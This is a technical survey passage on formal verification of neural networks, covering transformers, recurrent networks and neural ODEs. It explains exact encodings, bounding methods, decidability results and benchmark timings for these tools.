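The network warns a driver when the car is about to leave its lane. Its input is ten time steps from the past second, each with 14 features such as speed and distance from the lane centre. It has one layer with two attention heads of four coordinates each, and eight ReLUs per time step. The query is to find the smallest change to the last time step that alters the predicted direction of departure. Two of that step's features are binary and stay fixed, leaving only 12 unknown inputs.

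Even so, the program has about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables. Sorting the scores accounts for 2,000 of the binary variables, because each head has ten rows of ten scores and each row needs a 10 × 10 matrix of binary variables to describe its order.

Sorting is unnecessary because the constraints pᵢ = max(uᵢ − τ, 0) and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1 determine τ. The sum of the weights falls as τ increases, so only one value of τ gives a sum of 1. Encoding sparsemax with these constraints requires one binary variable per weight, or 200 for this network, and no quadratic constraints.

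Liao and colleagues instead shorten the search in two ways. They compute an interval for each sparsemax weight by setting its score to one limit and all other scores to the opposite limit. These intervals are usually about a tenth as wide as [0, 1]. They also search for a counterexample among the smallest changes first, then try larger ones in steps. The table shows the time in seconds for five randomly chosen inputs, with changes to the features totalling at most 0.05.

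| Method | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| no acceleration | 2,367 | over 3,600, unfinished |
| sparsemax intervals | 950 | 2,937 |
| outward search in steps of 0.005 | 278 | 1,277 |
| both, in steps of 0.01 | 223 | 644 |

The method then allowed a comparison of transformers with ReLU networks of similar size. Five networks of each type were each tested on 20 inputs. All 100 results for the ReLU networks were robust to changes totalling up to 0.01, compared with 69 of 100 for the transformers. The transformers were slightly more accurate, so accuracy was a poor guide to robustness here.

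"Exact" in this method means exact up to the solver's tolerances. By default, Gurobi lets a solution violate each constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, lets a binary variable be up to 10⁻⁵ away from a whole number, and stops when the best solution is provably within 0.01% of the optimum. As with dReal's tolerance on every neuron, small violations can add up from layer to layer. Gurobi also uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which led to false certificates from MIPVerify.

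The encoding adds another small gap. To decide whether a token belongs to the set with positive weights, it tests whether a quantity is at most 0 or at least 10⁻⁶, so the program excludes inputs for which the quantity lies in between. Changing the second condition to "at least 0" would close this gap safely, because when the quantity is exactly zero, the token's weight is zero whether or not the encoding includes it in the set.

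### Layer normalisation

A transformer usually normalises each token's vector before or after both attention and the feedforward part. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = wᵢ·(vᵢ − μ)/√(s² + c) + bᵢ

Here s² is the variance of the coordinates, c is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero, and wᵢ and bᵢ are trained parameters. Normalisation does not make the decidability question harder, because polynomials can describe r = 1/√(s² + c) as the positive solution of r²·(s² + c) = 1.

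Layer normalisation makes bounds looser because the function is very steep when the variance is small. Suppose a vector has two coordinates that differ by 2d, the constant added to the variance is c = 10⁻⁵, and the scale and shift are wᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0. The first normalised coordinate is then d/√(d² + c), which goes from −0.95 to 0.95 as d goes from −0.01 to 0.01. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately divides the largest numerator, 0.01, by the smallest denominator, 0.0032, and gets an upper bound of 3.16.

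A better limit is that, for any vector with D coordinates, no normalised coordinate can exceed √(D − 1) in size before multiplication by wᵢ. In the example this gives 1, close to the true maximum. For a vector with 16,384 coordinates it gives only about 128.

Liao and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the division, so that normalisation is linear. This did not reduce accuracy on the lane-departure task, where the one-layer sparsemax transformer classified 98.31% of cases correctly without the division and 98.01% with it. A result on such a small task is weak evidence about large models, which are much harder to train without normalisation. Someone who has to verify an existing model also cannot make this change.

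### Enumerating token sequences

If the inputs are token sequences, a program can verify a property by running the transformer on every permitted sequence, just as it can try every floating-point number for a network with one input.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used enumeration in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, on small transformers trained to return the largest of K numbers. Four numbers between 0 and 63 can form 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. They also constructed shorter proofs by analysing the models' weights. These proofs need fewer calculations, but the accuracy they guarantee cannot exceed the exact value found by enumeration.

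The number of sequences depends on the size of the vocabulary and grows exponentially with length. Large language models often have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens. The last column assumes a million runs per second, which is far faster than any large model runs today.

| Tokens that may vary freely | Sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 hours |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 66 years |
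| 10 | about 10⁵¹ | about 10³⁸ years |
| 1,000 | about 10⁵¹⁰⁷ | – |

Enumeration is still useful for properties that allow only a few changes. In a sentence of 20 words with eight synonyms each, there are 12,321 ways to replace at most two words, and a small classifier can process them in seconds. Replacing any one token in a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives 128 million prompts. Checking them all takes a lot of compute but is possible for a small model. Replacing any two tokens gives about 8 × 10¹⁵ prompts.

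### Branch-and-bound on vision transformers

Even a small image has far too many possible combinations of pixel values to enumerate. The strongest results on whole transformers with image inputs come from GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues used to verify 242 of 300 difficult images across the four small vision transformers mentioned earlier. They verified 22 without splitting and 235 when splitting only on the ReLUs, while DeepT verified 2.

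How GenBaB chooses which ReLU to split does not seem to explain why splitting helped so much, because an older heuristic verified the same number of images on all four networks. Shi and colleagues had trained these networks to resist attacks and used ReLU in the feedforward layers. Many vision transformers use GELU instead, so they have no ReLUs to split, and the results do not show how well GenBaB would work on them.

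After 300 seconds per image, 58 of the 300 images had neither a proof nor a counterexample. More images remain undecided for larger networks. Shi and colleagues also tested GenBaB on the three attention classifiers of Wei and colleagues, using 500 MNIST images and pixel changes of up to 0.02.

| Network | Wei and colleagues | No splitting | GenBaB | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
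| small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

GenBaB left 13 images undecided on the small network and 250 on the large one, although all three networks have only one attention layer.

More recent bounds have not closed this gap. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested Vertex-Softmax on a complete block with attention, a residual connection and a feedforward part, trained on images of clothing. Combining it with CROWN raised the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified from 5.6% to 14.0%, for pixel changes of up to 0.02.

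### The number of operations

The size of a transformer matters because a verifier must bound every nonlinear operation. The table compares one layer of the lane-departure network with one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024 along with its dimensions. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 attention heads of 128 coordinates each, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

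| Operations in one layer | Lane-departure network, 10 tokens | Llama 3.1 405B, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| products of queries and keys | 800 | 8.2 billion |
| products of weights and values | 800 | 8.2 billion |
| attention weights | 200 | 64 million |
| activation functions | 80 | 53 million |
| products in gated units | none | 53 million |
| squares in normalisation | none | 33 million |

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 such layers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens involves about 2 trillion products. The number of attention products grows with the square of the prompt's length, so the model's full context of about 128,000 tokens involves about 16,000 times as many.

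The verifier runs out of memory long before it starts to split. GenBaB saves linear bounds, in terms of the network's inputs, for every value it may later split. If only the embedding of the first token may vary, there are 16,384 unknowns, and storing one linear bound for each attention score in a single layer would take about 4.2 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. The verifier needs both a lower and an upper bound for each score.

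Splitting the work across several processors helps only to a limited extent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights and bounds of a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons between two GPUs, which reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, the method had to use interval arithmetic for some intermediate values, and in a network with six layers its bounds were off by up to 792. Another method kept the bounds identical but reduced peak memory by only 34–39%. These experiments did not include transformers.

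The largest transformer with a sound bound published in 2025 or 2026 seems to be TinyBERT, which Liu and colleagues analysed with BuFFeT. The standard four-layer version has about 14.5 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 28,000 times as many. The bounds covered only changes to a single word's embedding, and the method is incomplete. For large language models, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point to statistical methods and runtime monitoring, neither of which proves that a property holds for every input.

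### Finding a property to prove

Faster verifiers would not be enough for many uses of language models, because a verifier can only check properties written as formulas. Some useful properties can be written this way, such as the rule that every key must have a permitted value. Sälzer and colleagues also mention a spam filter whose user wants the smallest set of suspicious words that always leads to rejection. For each candidate set, a verifier would look for an accepted text that contains every word in the set.

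Nobody has a formula for whether an answer is harmful or true. A developer could train a second network to classify answers as harmful or false, and verify the two networks together. The proof would then show that the second network never flags an answer from the first, so it would be only as useful as the second network is accurate.

The usual robustness property for text allows a word's embedding to move a small distance in any direction. If that region contains no other word's embedding, the certificate covers only the original text. A larger region might include synonyms, but it would also include many points that correspond to no word, and a counterexample at such a point may be irrelevant.

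Text generation is also difficult to verify because the model reads each token it has produced before choosing the next. Sälzer and colleagues restrict their study to encoders because encoder–decoder transformers, which can generate text of any length, are powerful enough to make almost every such question undecidable. If generation is limited to 100 tokens, a verifier could in principle copy the model 100 times. Each copy would end with a choice among about 128,000 tokens, and the verifier would have to follow every choice that the bounds do not exclude.

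## Recurrent networks: unrolling and invariants

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and passes a hidden state from each step to the next. At step t it computes

hₜ = ρ(W·xₜ + H·hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the new input, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, ρ is the activation function, and the weights W and H and the bias b are the same at every step. The hidden state starts at zero. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a small example with a single ReLU unit:

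hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the hidden states 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) also has a second state, the cell state c. At each step, an LSTM computes four weighted sums fₜ, iₜ, oₜ and gₜ from xₜ and hₜ₋₁, and then

cₜ = σ(fₜ)·cₜ₋₁ + σ(iₜ)·tanh(gₜ)

hₜ = σ(oₜ)·tanh(cₜ)

The three sigmoids are gates that control how much of the old cell state to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the result to output. Each LSTM unit contains five curved activations and three products per step.

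### Unrolling

For a fixed number of steps, a verifier can copy the network once per step and feed the hidden neurons of each copy into the next. This is called unrolling, and it gives an equivalent feedforward network that takes the whole sequence as input. According to Jacoby and colleagues, unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes.

If the units are ReLUs, a complete verifier for feedforward networks can decide every query about the unrolled network, but that network grows with each time step. Eight ReLU units have 256 combinations of phases in one step and about 10⁴⁸ in 20 steps, and practical sequences can have hundreds of steps. An LSTM with 32 units unrolls over seven steps into a network with 1,120 curved activations and 672 products. The unrolled LSTM has the same theoretical limits as other smooth networks of fixed depth.

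Some methods avoid copying the network by computing the set of reachable states step by step. *NNV* (2020) describes a verification tool that represents such sets as stars. A star consists of a centre and a combination of basis vectors, with linear constraints on the coefficients. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes only the centre and the basis vectors, and fixing a ReLU's phase adds one constraint. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extends the tool to LSTMs. Because LSTM gates are curved, a finite collection of stars can enclose the reachable set but generally can't represent it exactly.

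*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets for ReLU networks with hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes in which some noise symbols can only be −1 or 1. The method avoids unrolling, but at each step every ReLU that can be in either phase adds one such binary symbol, so the number of binary choices still grows with the number of steps.

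To limit this growth, Zhang and Xu treat only a chosen number of ReLUs exactly, giving priority to those with the largest triangle relaxations, and enclose the others in triangles. For a pre-activation interval [l, u] that contains zero, the triangle's area is |l|·u/2, so a ReLU on [−2, 2] (area 2) takes priority over one on [−0.1, 3] (area 0.15).

The method can also work backwards to find every starting state that leads to a given target. In this setting, one recurrent network controls a physical system and another approximates the system, so the sets are exact only for the approximation.

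### Verification without a step limit

A verifier can unroll a recurrent ReLU network one more step at a time and check each unrolled version. This eventually finds a violation if one exists, but otherwise runs forever. No algorithm can stop with the correct answer for every such network.

Recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines, as Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the early 1990s. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The network stores the tape as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 representing a 0 bit and the digit 3 representing a 1 bit. The bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64.

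| Operation on the stored number x | Formula | Result for x = 55/64 |
|---|---|---|
| read the first bit, b | ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3) | 1 |
| delete the first bit | 4x − 1 − 2b | 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4 |
| add a bit of 0 in front | (x + 1)/4 | 119/256, or 0.1313 in base 4 |

In the base-4 encoding, numbers that start with 1 are at most ½ and numbers that start with 3 are at least ¾, which leaves room for a slope between them. Ordinary binary would not work because reading the first bit would require a jump at ½, and a ReLU network is continuous.

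The network stores the tape to the left of the Turing machine's head as one number and the tape to the right as another. Moving the head deletes a bit from one number and adds it to the other. Deciding whether the network ever reaches the "stopped" state therefore means solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Bournez and colleagues adapt this construction to verification queries, where the inputs range over a box. Most numbers in a box do not encode a tape. For example, 0.6 is not a valid encoding because its first base-4 digit is 2. There are gaps between the valid encodings, so a continuous function that maps every number in an interval to a valid encoding must be constant. Their network instead checks each digit as the machine reads it. A fourth value starts at zero and becomes permanently positive at the first invalid digit, and the query only counts runs in which this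 value stays at zero.

The result is a ReLU network four neurons wide that runs on its own output. The complexity of deciding whether it can reach a given region depends on the step limit:

| Step limit | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T, written as T symbols (unary) | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| none | undecidable |

In the first row, a program can check a suggested starting point by running the network for T steps. In the second row, a limit of a million steps takes only 20 bits to write, so running the network can take exponentially longer than reading the query.

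The difficulty here comes from the unlimited number of time steps rather than from smoothness, since the network is piecewise-linear. Verification is decidable for any fixed number of steps. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable even for a single starting point, although checking any fixed number of steps from that point only requires running the network.

Allowing a tolerance on the output makes the problem decidable for smooth networks of fixed depth, but not for recurrent networks without a step limit. Bournez and colleagues prove that no algorithm can approximate the worst-case output of such a recurrent network to within a fixed error below ¼.

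However, the construction needs exact arithmetic inside the network. Each deletion multiplies x by 4, so an error of 10⁻⁷ grows to about 0.1 after ten deletions. Bournez and colleagues believe that verification becomes easier for networks that never increase the distance between two states, but have not proved it. Their width-6 result for smooth activations assumes that the step limit is written in unary, and the question is still open for a limit written in binary.

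### State space models

State space models are a recent alternative to transformers for processing sequences. Each layer updates its hidden state linearly:

hₜ = A(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) assume that a ReLU network then computes the layer's output from hₜ and xₜ. They ask whether such a model accepts at least one input sequence, the question Sälzer and colleagues studied for transformer encoders.

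This problem is undecidable too. The proof uses Minsky machines, simple computers with two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero. The input sequence lists the steps of a supposed run of the machine. One layer adds up the changes to get the counter values, and the rest of the model checks that every step follows the machine's program. The model therefore accepts some sequence exactly when the machine halts. The counters change by at most one per step, so about log n bits are enough for a sequence of length n.

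The complexity also depends on the matrix A. In time-invariant models A is fixed, while in diagonal models it can depend on the input but has nonzero entries only on the diagonal.

| Restriction | Time-invariant | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| none, or about log n bits per number | undecidable | undecidable |
| length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| length limit in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
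| constant number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| number of bits given in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| number of bits given in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

The fourth row describes deployed models, which store numbers in a fixed format. If such a model accepts any sequence, it accepts one of at most exponential length. A program can search for that sequence symbol by symbol, storing only the current state. This search needs little memory but may take a long time. The problem is in NP for a feedforward network with 32-bit numbers, so unlimited sequence length probably makes verification harder even when every number has finite precision.

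### Proving a property with an invariant

An invariant is a condition on the hidden state that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If the invariant also implies the property, the property holds at every step, and the verifier never has to unroll the network.

Jacoby and colleagues replace each memory unit with an ordinary input m and add one more input for the step number t. They then assume only that m satisfies a bound that depends on t. The new network has one more node than the original, however many steps the property covers.

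Take the single ReLU unit above, with inputs between −3 and 3. The claim is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. Let m be the value stored before step t. The candidate invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1), and the proof has three parts:

1. **Start:** at t = 1, m is 0 and the bound is also 0.
2. **Step:** if m ≤ 3(t − 1) and the input is at most 3, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for the next step.
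3. **Property:** at t = 5, m is at most 12, so the output is at most 15.

Jacoby and colleagues pass the second and third parts to Marabou as ordinary queries about a feedforward ReLU network. The step limit matters in this example because six inputs of 3 give an output of 18.

The method finds the invariant automatically by searching for a bound of the form m ≤ α(t − 1). It increases α if a step does not preserve the bound, and decreases α if the bound holds but is too weak to prove the property. Starting with α between −8 and 8, it tries 0 (not preserved), 4 (too weak, since it allows an output of 19), 2 (not preserved) and finally 3.

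The search is harder when a layer has several units, because each unit's bound depends on the others. Suppose a unit receives m₁ + m₂ − x, with bounds m₁ ≤ 8(t − 1) and m₂ ≤ 0. The bound on m₁ is preserved because the sum is at most 8(t − 1) + 3, which is less than 8t. If the bound on m₂ has to rise to 2(t − 1), the sum can reach 10t − 7, which exceeds 8t from the fourth step on. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer program to find initial bounds for all units in a layer together.

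### When an invariant fails

A failed attempt proves nothing about the network. Consider a unit that halves its old value at each step:

hₜ = ReLU(½·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with inputs between 0 and 1

The stored value never reaches 2, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … stays below 2. The claim that the output stays below 3 for 20 steps is therefore true. But a bound of the form m ≤ α(t − 1) needs α ≥ 1 to cover the first step. Even with α = 1, the bound allows m = 19 at t = 20, which gives an output of 10.5. The solver therefore returns a counterexample with a stored value that the network can never reach.

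The constant bound m ≤ 2 proves the claim for an unlimited number of steps, since ½·2 + 1 = 2. The failure therefore came from the form of the bound, not from the network. A bound can also hold for every state the network reaches and still fail the step check, because the check starts from every value the bound allows.

Invariants also work for smooth units, such as hₜ = tanh(½·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with inputs xₜ between −0.1 and 0.1. If hₜ₋₁ lies in [−0.2, 0.2], then |hₜ| is at most tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.1974, so [−0.2, 0.2] is an invariant for any number of steps. The check has a margin of about 0.0026, which branch-and-bound or dReal can handle. The smallest symmetric invariant, about [−0.195, 0.195], would leave no margin, so it helps to choose a slightly larger one that still implies the property.

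The undecidability results imply that no program can find a proof or a counterexample in every case, but such proofs may still exist for particular networks.

### The speed-up over unrolling

Jacoby and colleagues compared their tool, RnnVerify, with RNSVerify, an earlier tool that unrolls the network. On one query with 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had produced no answer after 24 hours. RnnVerify was therefore more than 34,000 times faster on this query, but the network was small, and the team had trained it to suit RNSVerify's technical limits.

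They also ran RnnVerify on six larger speaker-recognition networks with ReLU activations and about 220 neurons each, counting the inputs and outputs. Most of the hidden neurons had no memory, because the recurrent layers had only two, four or eight memory units. The 2,850 queries covered 2 to 20 steps and allowed each input to change by up to 0.01 at every step. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and left the rest undecided. It generally proved fewer queries as the number of steps increased, because the linear bounds keep growing while the neurons' values usually do not.

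Each query compared the winning speaker only with the runner-up, so a proof does not rule out that one of the other 18 speakers could win instead. Proving full robustness would require more queries.

### Bounds for LSTM cells

RnnVerify does not support LSTMs. Verifiers that do usually fix the number of steps and propagate linear bounds through them. PROVER, from *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), bounds the gate products σ(x)·tanh(y) and σ(x)·y directly instead of bounding the factors first. It finds a lower plane much as LinSyn finds its lines. It uses a linear program to fit the plane to 100 sampled points, then lowers the plane by its maximum excess over the product in the box. This maximum occurs at a corner of the box or where a derivative is zero, and PROVER finds the zero-derivative points by solving polynomial equations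 of degree four or less in σ(x) or tanh(y). It can therefore calculate the maximum directly, without LinSyn's dReal check. The paper's worked example contains an error, since one of its lower planes for σ(x)·tanh(y) is positive at y = 0, where the product is zero. The formulas for lowering the plane are correct, so the error seems to be confined to the example.

PROVER can also compute five candidate planes from different parts of the box and use gradient descent to find the weighted average that gives the best bound on the network's output. The table shows the percentage of MNIST images certified with and without this optimisation. Each image is cut into a sequence of frames for the LSTM, and every pixel may change by up to 0.01.

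| Frames | Layers | Units per layer | One plane | Optimised planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% | 63% |

With optimised planes, adding layers or units did not reduce the share, but going from four to seven frames reduced it from 91% to 63%. Errors from early frames pass through every later step. In another test, where only one frame could change, PROVER certified smaller changes to early frames than to late ones.

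Ryou and colleagues also certified speech classifiers, which convert the sound wave into frequency data before passing it to the LSTM. On a task with 35 spoken words, PROVER certified 46% of the correctly classified recordings for changes of −100 decibels relative to the signal. The guarantee covers only very faint noise, at one hundred-thousandth of the signal's peak amplitude.

Shi and colleagues compared PROVER with α,β-CROWN and with GenBaB, which can split both the gates and the cell states of an LSTM. The MNIST network is the seven-frame network from the table above. For CIFAR-10, they again kept only difficult images and allowed pixel changes of up to 1/255.

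| Network | PROVER | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 frames, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

On MNIST, α,β-CROWN without splitting verified 19 more images than PROVER, and splitting added only two. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, splitting raised the count from 9 to 14 but left 86 images undecided. Splitting helped far more on the vision transformers, where nearly all of the gain came from splitting ReLUs, which these LSTMs don't have.

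## Neural ordinary differential equations

A recurrent network updates its state in separate steps. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, changes its state continuously. A network g gives the rate of change,

z′(t) = g(z(t)), where z(0) is the input,

and the output is the state z(T) at time T. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, date the idea to 2018 and describe two uses. In a classifier, a neural ODE replaces several similar layers. The developer fixes T before training, usually at 1, and only the final state matters. In a model of a physical system, the user chooses T, and a property may concern every moment up to T.

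### Why ReLU does not restore exactness

If g contains tanh or sigmoid, a verifier faces the same difficulty as in a feedforward network. Solving the equation causes a second difficulty, which remains even if g uses only ReLU. Take

z′ = 1 + ReLU(z), with z(0) = a between −1 and 0, and T = 1

The state rises at speed 1 until it reaches zero at time −a. It then follows z′ = 1 + z, which gives z(1) = e^(1+a) − 1. A single ReLU therefore makes the output an exponential function of the input, and no finite case split makes that function linear. With two or more variables, the state can also rotate, which introduces sine and cosine terms into the solution.

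*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) treats a ReLU neural ODE as a hybrid system, which has finitely many modes, each with its own differential equation, and rules for switching between them. The equation in each mode is linear apart from a constant term, and the verification tool SpaceEx can enclose its solutions. The paper uses this to verify other nonlinear systems by training a ReLU neural ODE to imitate each one, proving a bound on the error, and adding that error to the neural ODE as a disturbance.

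With a tolerance, the δ-decision theorem makes the problem decidable for any fixed T.

### One step of validated integration

An ordinary solver computes an approximate solution without a guaranteed error limit. Validated integration instead computes a set that certainly contains every solution. Take the equation

z′ = g(z) = −z + ½·tanh(z)

with a start anywhere in [0.9, 1.1] and a time step of h = 0.1.

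1. Find a box that the solution cannot leave during the step. Guess [0.8, 1.1]. Interval arithmetic gives speeds between −0.768 and −0.399 on this box, so in 0.1 time units the state falls by at most 0.0768. It therefore stays in [0.823, 1.1], which lies inside the guess and confirms it. If the check fails, the solver tries a larger box or a shorter step.
2. Expand the solution in a Taylor series. For some time τ during the step, z(h) = z(0) + h·g(z(0)) + ½h²·z″(τ). By the chain rule, z″ = g′(z)·g(z), where g′(z) = −½ − ½·tanh²(z).
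3. Bound the remainder on the box from the first step. There g′ lies between −0.821 and −0.720, so z″ lies between 0.287 and 0.631, and the last term lies between 0.0014 and 0.0032.
4. Evaluate the other terms on the starting interval. They add up to 0.9·z(0) + 0.05·tanh(z(0)), which increases with z(0) and ranges from 0.8458 to 1.0301.

Adding the remainder gives [0.8472, 1.0333]. The true range is about [0.8478, 1.0328]. The solver starts the next step from the computed interval and continues until it reaches T. Practical tools use more Taylor terms. With terms up to order k, the remainder is proportional to h^(k+1).

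### How enclosures grow

The fourth step combined the two terms in z(0) before evaluating them. If the solver had bounded z(0) and h·g(z(0)) separately, the result would have been about [0.827, 1.054], which is 13% wider than the starting interval, although the true range narrows by about 7%. Bounding the terms separately widens the interval by at least 10% each time, so after 50 steps it would be more than 23 wide, while the true range would be narrower than 0.017.

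In two dimensions, the shape of the set causes a further loss. The equations z₁′ = −z₂ and z₂′ = z₁ rotate every point around the origin. After an eighth of a turn, a square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. If the solver draws a new box after every eighth of a turn, the box is 16 times as wide after a full turn, although the square is back where it started. Drawing boxes more often increases this factor towards e^(2π), or about 535.

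This loss is called the wrapping effect. Zonotopes reduce it because they can rotate with the set. Some tools use Taylor models, which describe the state by a polynomial plus an interval for the error. They include Flow* and verifyode, the solver in TUHH's *DEMOTAYLORMODEL Short demonstration of the Taylor model toolbox*. But the equations are usually nonlinear, so every step adds new error terms, and the tool must merge some of them to keep the calculation manageable. NNV's settings include the number of Taylor terms and the permitted complexity of the zonotopes, according to VeriVITAL's guide *Neural ODEs*.

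### NNVODE

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues extended NNV into NNVODE, which they describe as the first deterministic verification framework for networks that mix neural ODEs with ordinary layers. The ordinary layers can be convolutional, pooling, batch-normalisation or fully connected, with activations such as ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. NNVODE is sound but incomplete, and it works by computing an enclosure of each layer's outputs and passing it to the next layer.

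The method for a neural ODE depends on whether g is linear. If it is, z(T) is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so a star set remains a star set and the only error is numerical. If g is nonlinear, NNVODE uses zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes from CORA, a toolbox for enclosing solutions of differential equations.

The table shows selected times in seconds for computing the reachable set. The third column gives the uncertainty in the input.

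| Benchmark | Time horizon | Uncertainty | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear spiral | 10 | 0.05 | 3.7 | – | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| nonlinear spiral | 10 | 0.05 | – | 106.7 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| fixed-point attractor | 10 | 0.01 | – | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| cart with a pole | 2 | 0.0001 | – | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

Flow* exceeded the two-hour limit on every nonlinear benchmark, and GoTube found no solution for the linear spiral. JuliaReach was by far the fastest on the cart benchmark, and its reachable sets were the smallest on every benchmark except the linear spiral. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only three to five settings per tool and say they are not experts in all the tools, so an expert might get better times.

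The number of state variables affects running time most. On a damped oscillator, adding one state variable and then a second raised the time for the fastest zonotope method from 34 to 146 and then 441 seconds. The other three methods exceeded two hours with two extra variables. In a cruise-control test, the calculation took 0.86 seconds when a linear neural ODE modeled the cars and 999 seconds when a nonlinear one did.

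NNVODE also verified MNIST classifiers, using 50 images for each. When every pixel could change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, it proved the fully connected networks robust for 96–98% of the images, taking at most about half a second per image. It proved the convolutional networks robust for 86–100% of the images, but the largest network took 29 minutes per image. The neural ODE in each of these classifiers was linear, so the results show little about classifiers with nonlinear neural ODEs.

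### Faster methods with boxes

*Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (AIhub, 2026), an interview with Abdelrahman Sayed, attributes the heavy computation existing tools require to the complicated sets they use. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) instead uses boxes, which take less time to compute but are usually looser.

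Mixed monotonicity works by following the ends of the box. Consider

z₁′ = −z₁ + ½·tanh(z₂)

z₂′ = −z₂ − ½·tanh(z₁)

The derivative of z₁ increases with z₂, so the lower bound of z₁ follows the first equation with z₂ at its lower bound, and the upper bound of z₁ uses the upper bound of z₂. The derivative of z₂ decreases as z₁ increases, so the lower bound of z₂ uses the upper bound of z₁, and the upper bound of z₂ uses the lower bound of z₁. This replaces two equations with a box of starting points by four equations with a single starting point. A rigorous proof still has to bound the error in solving them, but that is much easier from a single point.

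If a speed can either rise or fall as some variable increases, the method needs an extra error term. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) describes this for ordinary functions, evaluating the function at two opposite corners of the box and then widening the result where the derivative can have either sign. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) applies the same idea to physical systems, using bounds on the controller from an existing network verifier.

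The wrapping effect still applies to boxes. For the rotating square, the four equations make the width of the box grow as e^t, again by a factor of 535 in a full turn.

Sayed and colleagues also use the fact that two solutions with different starting points never meet. The boundary of the input set therefore maps onto the boundary of the output set, and if the output boundary stays inside a safe region without holes, so does the whole output set. In *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022) needed 10,000 small pieces to cover the whole input square of an invertible two-input tanh network, but only 400 to cover its boundary. The advantage shrinks in higher dimensions. A ten-dimensional box with ten parts per side has 10¹⁰ pieces, while its 20 faces have 2 × 10¹⁰, although these pieces are thinner.

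Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) write in *TNODEV* that earlier tools for neural ODEs enclose the outputs once and stop. Their tool also searches for counterexamples and refines the input set when the enclosure is too loose. If a verifier shrinks both the pieces of the input set and the time steps, its error at a fixed time T tends to zero, so in principle it can settle every claim with a nonzero margin. But the error can grow by a factor of e^(LT), where L is the Lipschitz constant of g. For L = 10 and T = 1, this factor is about 22,000.

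Graphics processors make such refinement faster. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports a roughly hundredfold speed-up over existing tools in one comparison, at comparable tightness. Splitting the inputs in parallel made the reachable sets much smaller and increased the running time modestly.

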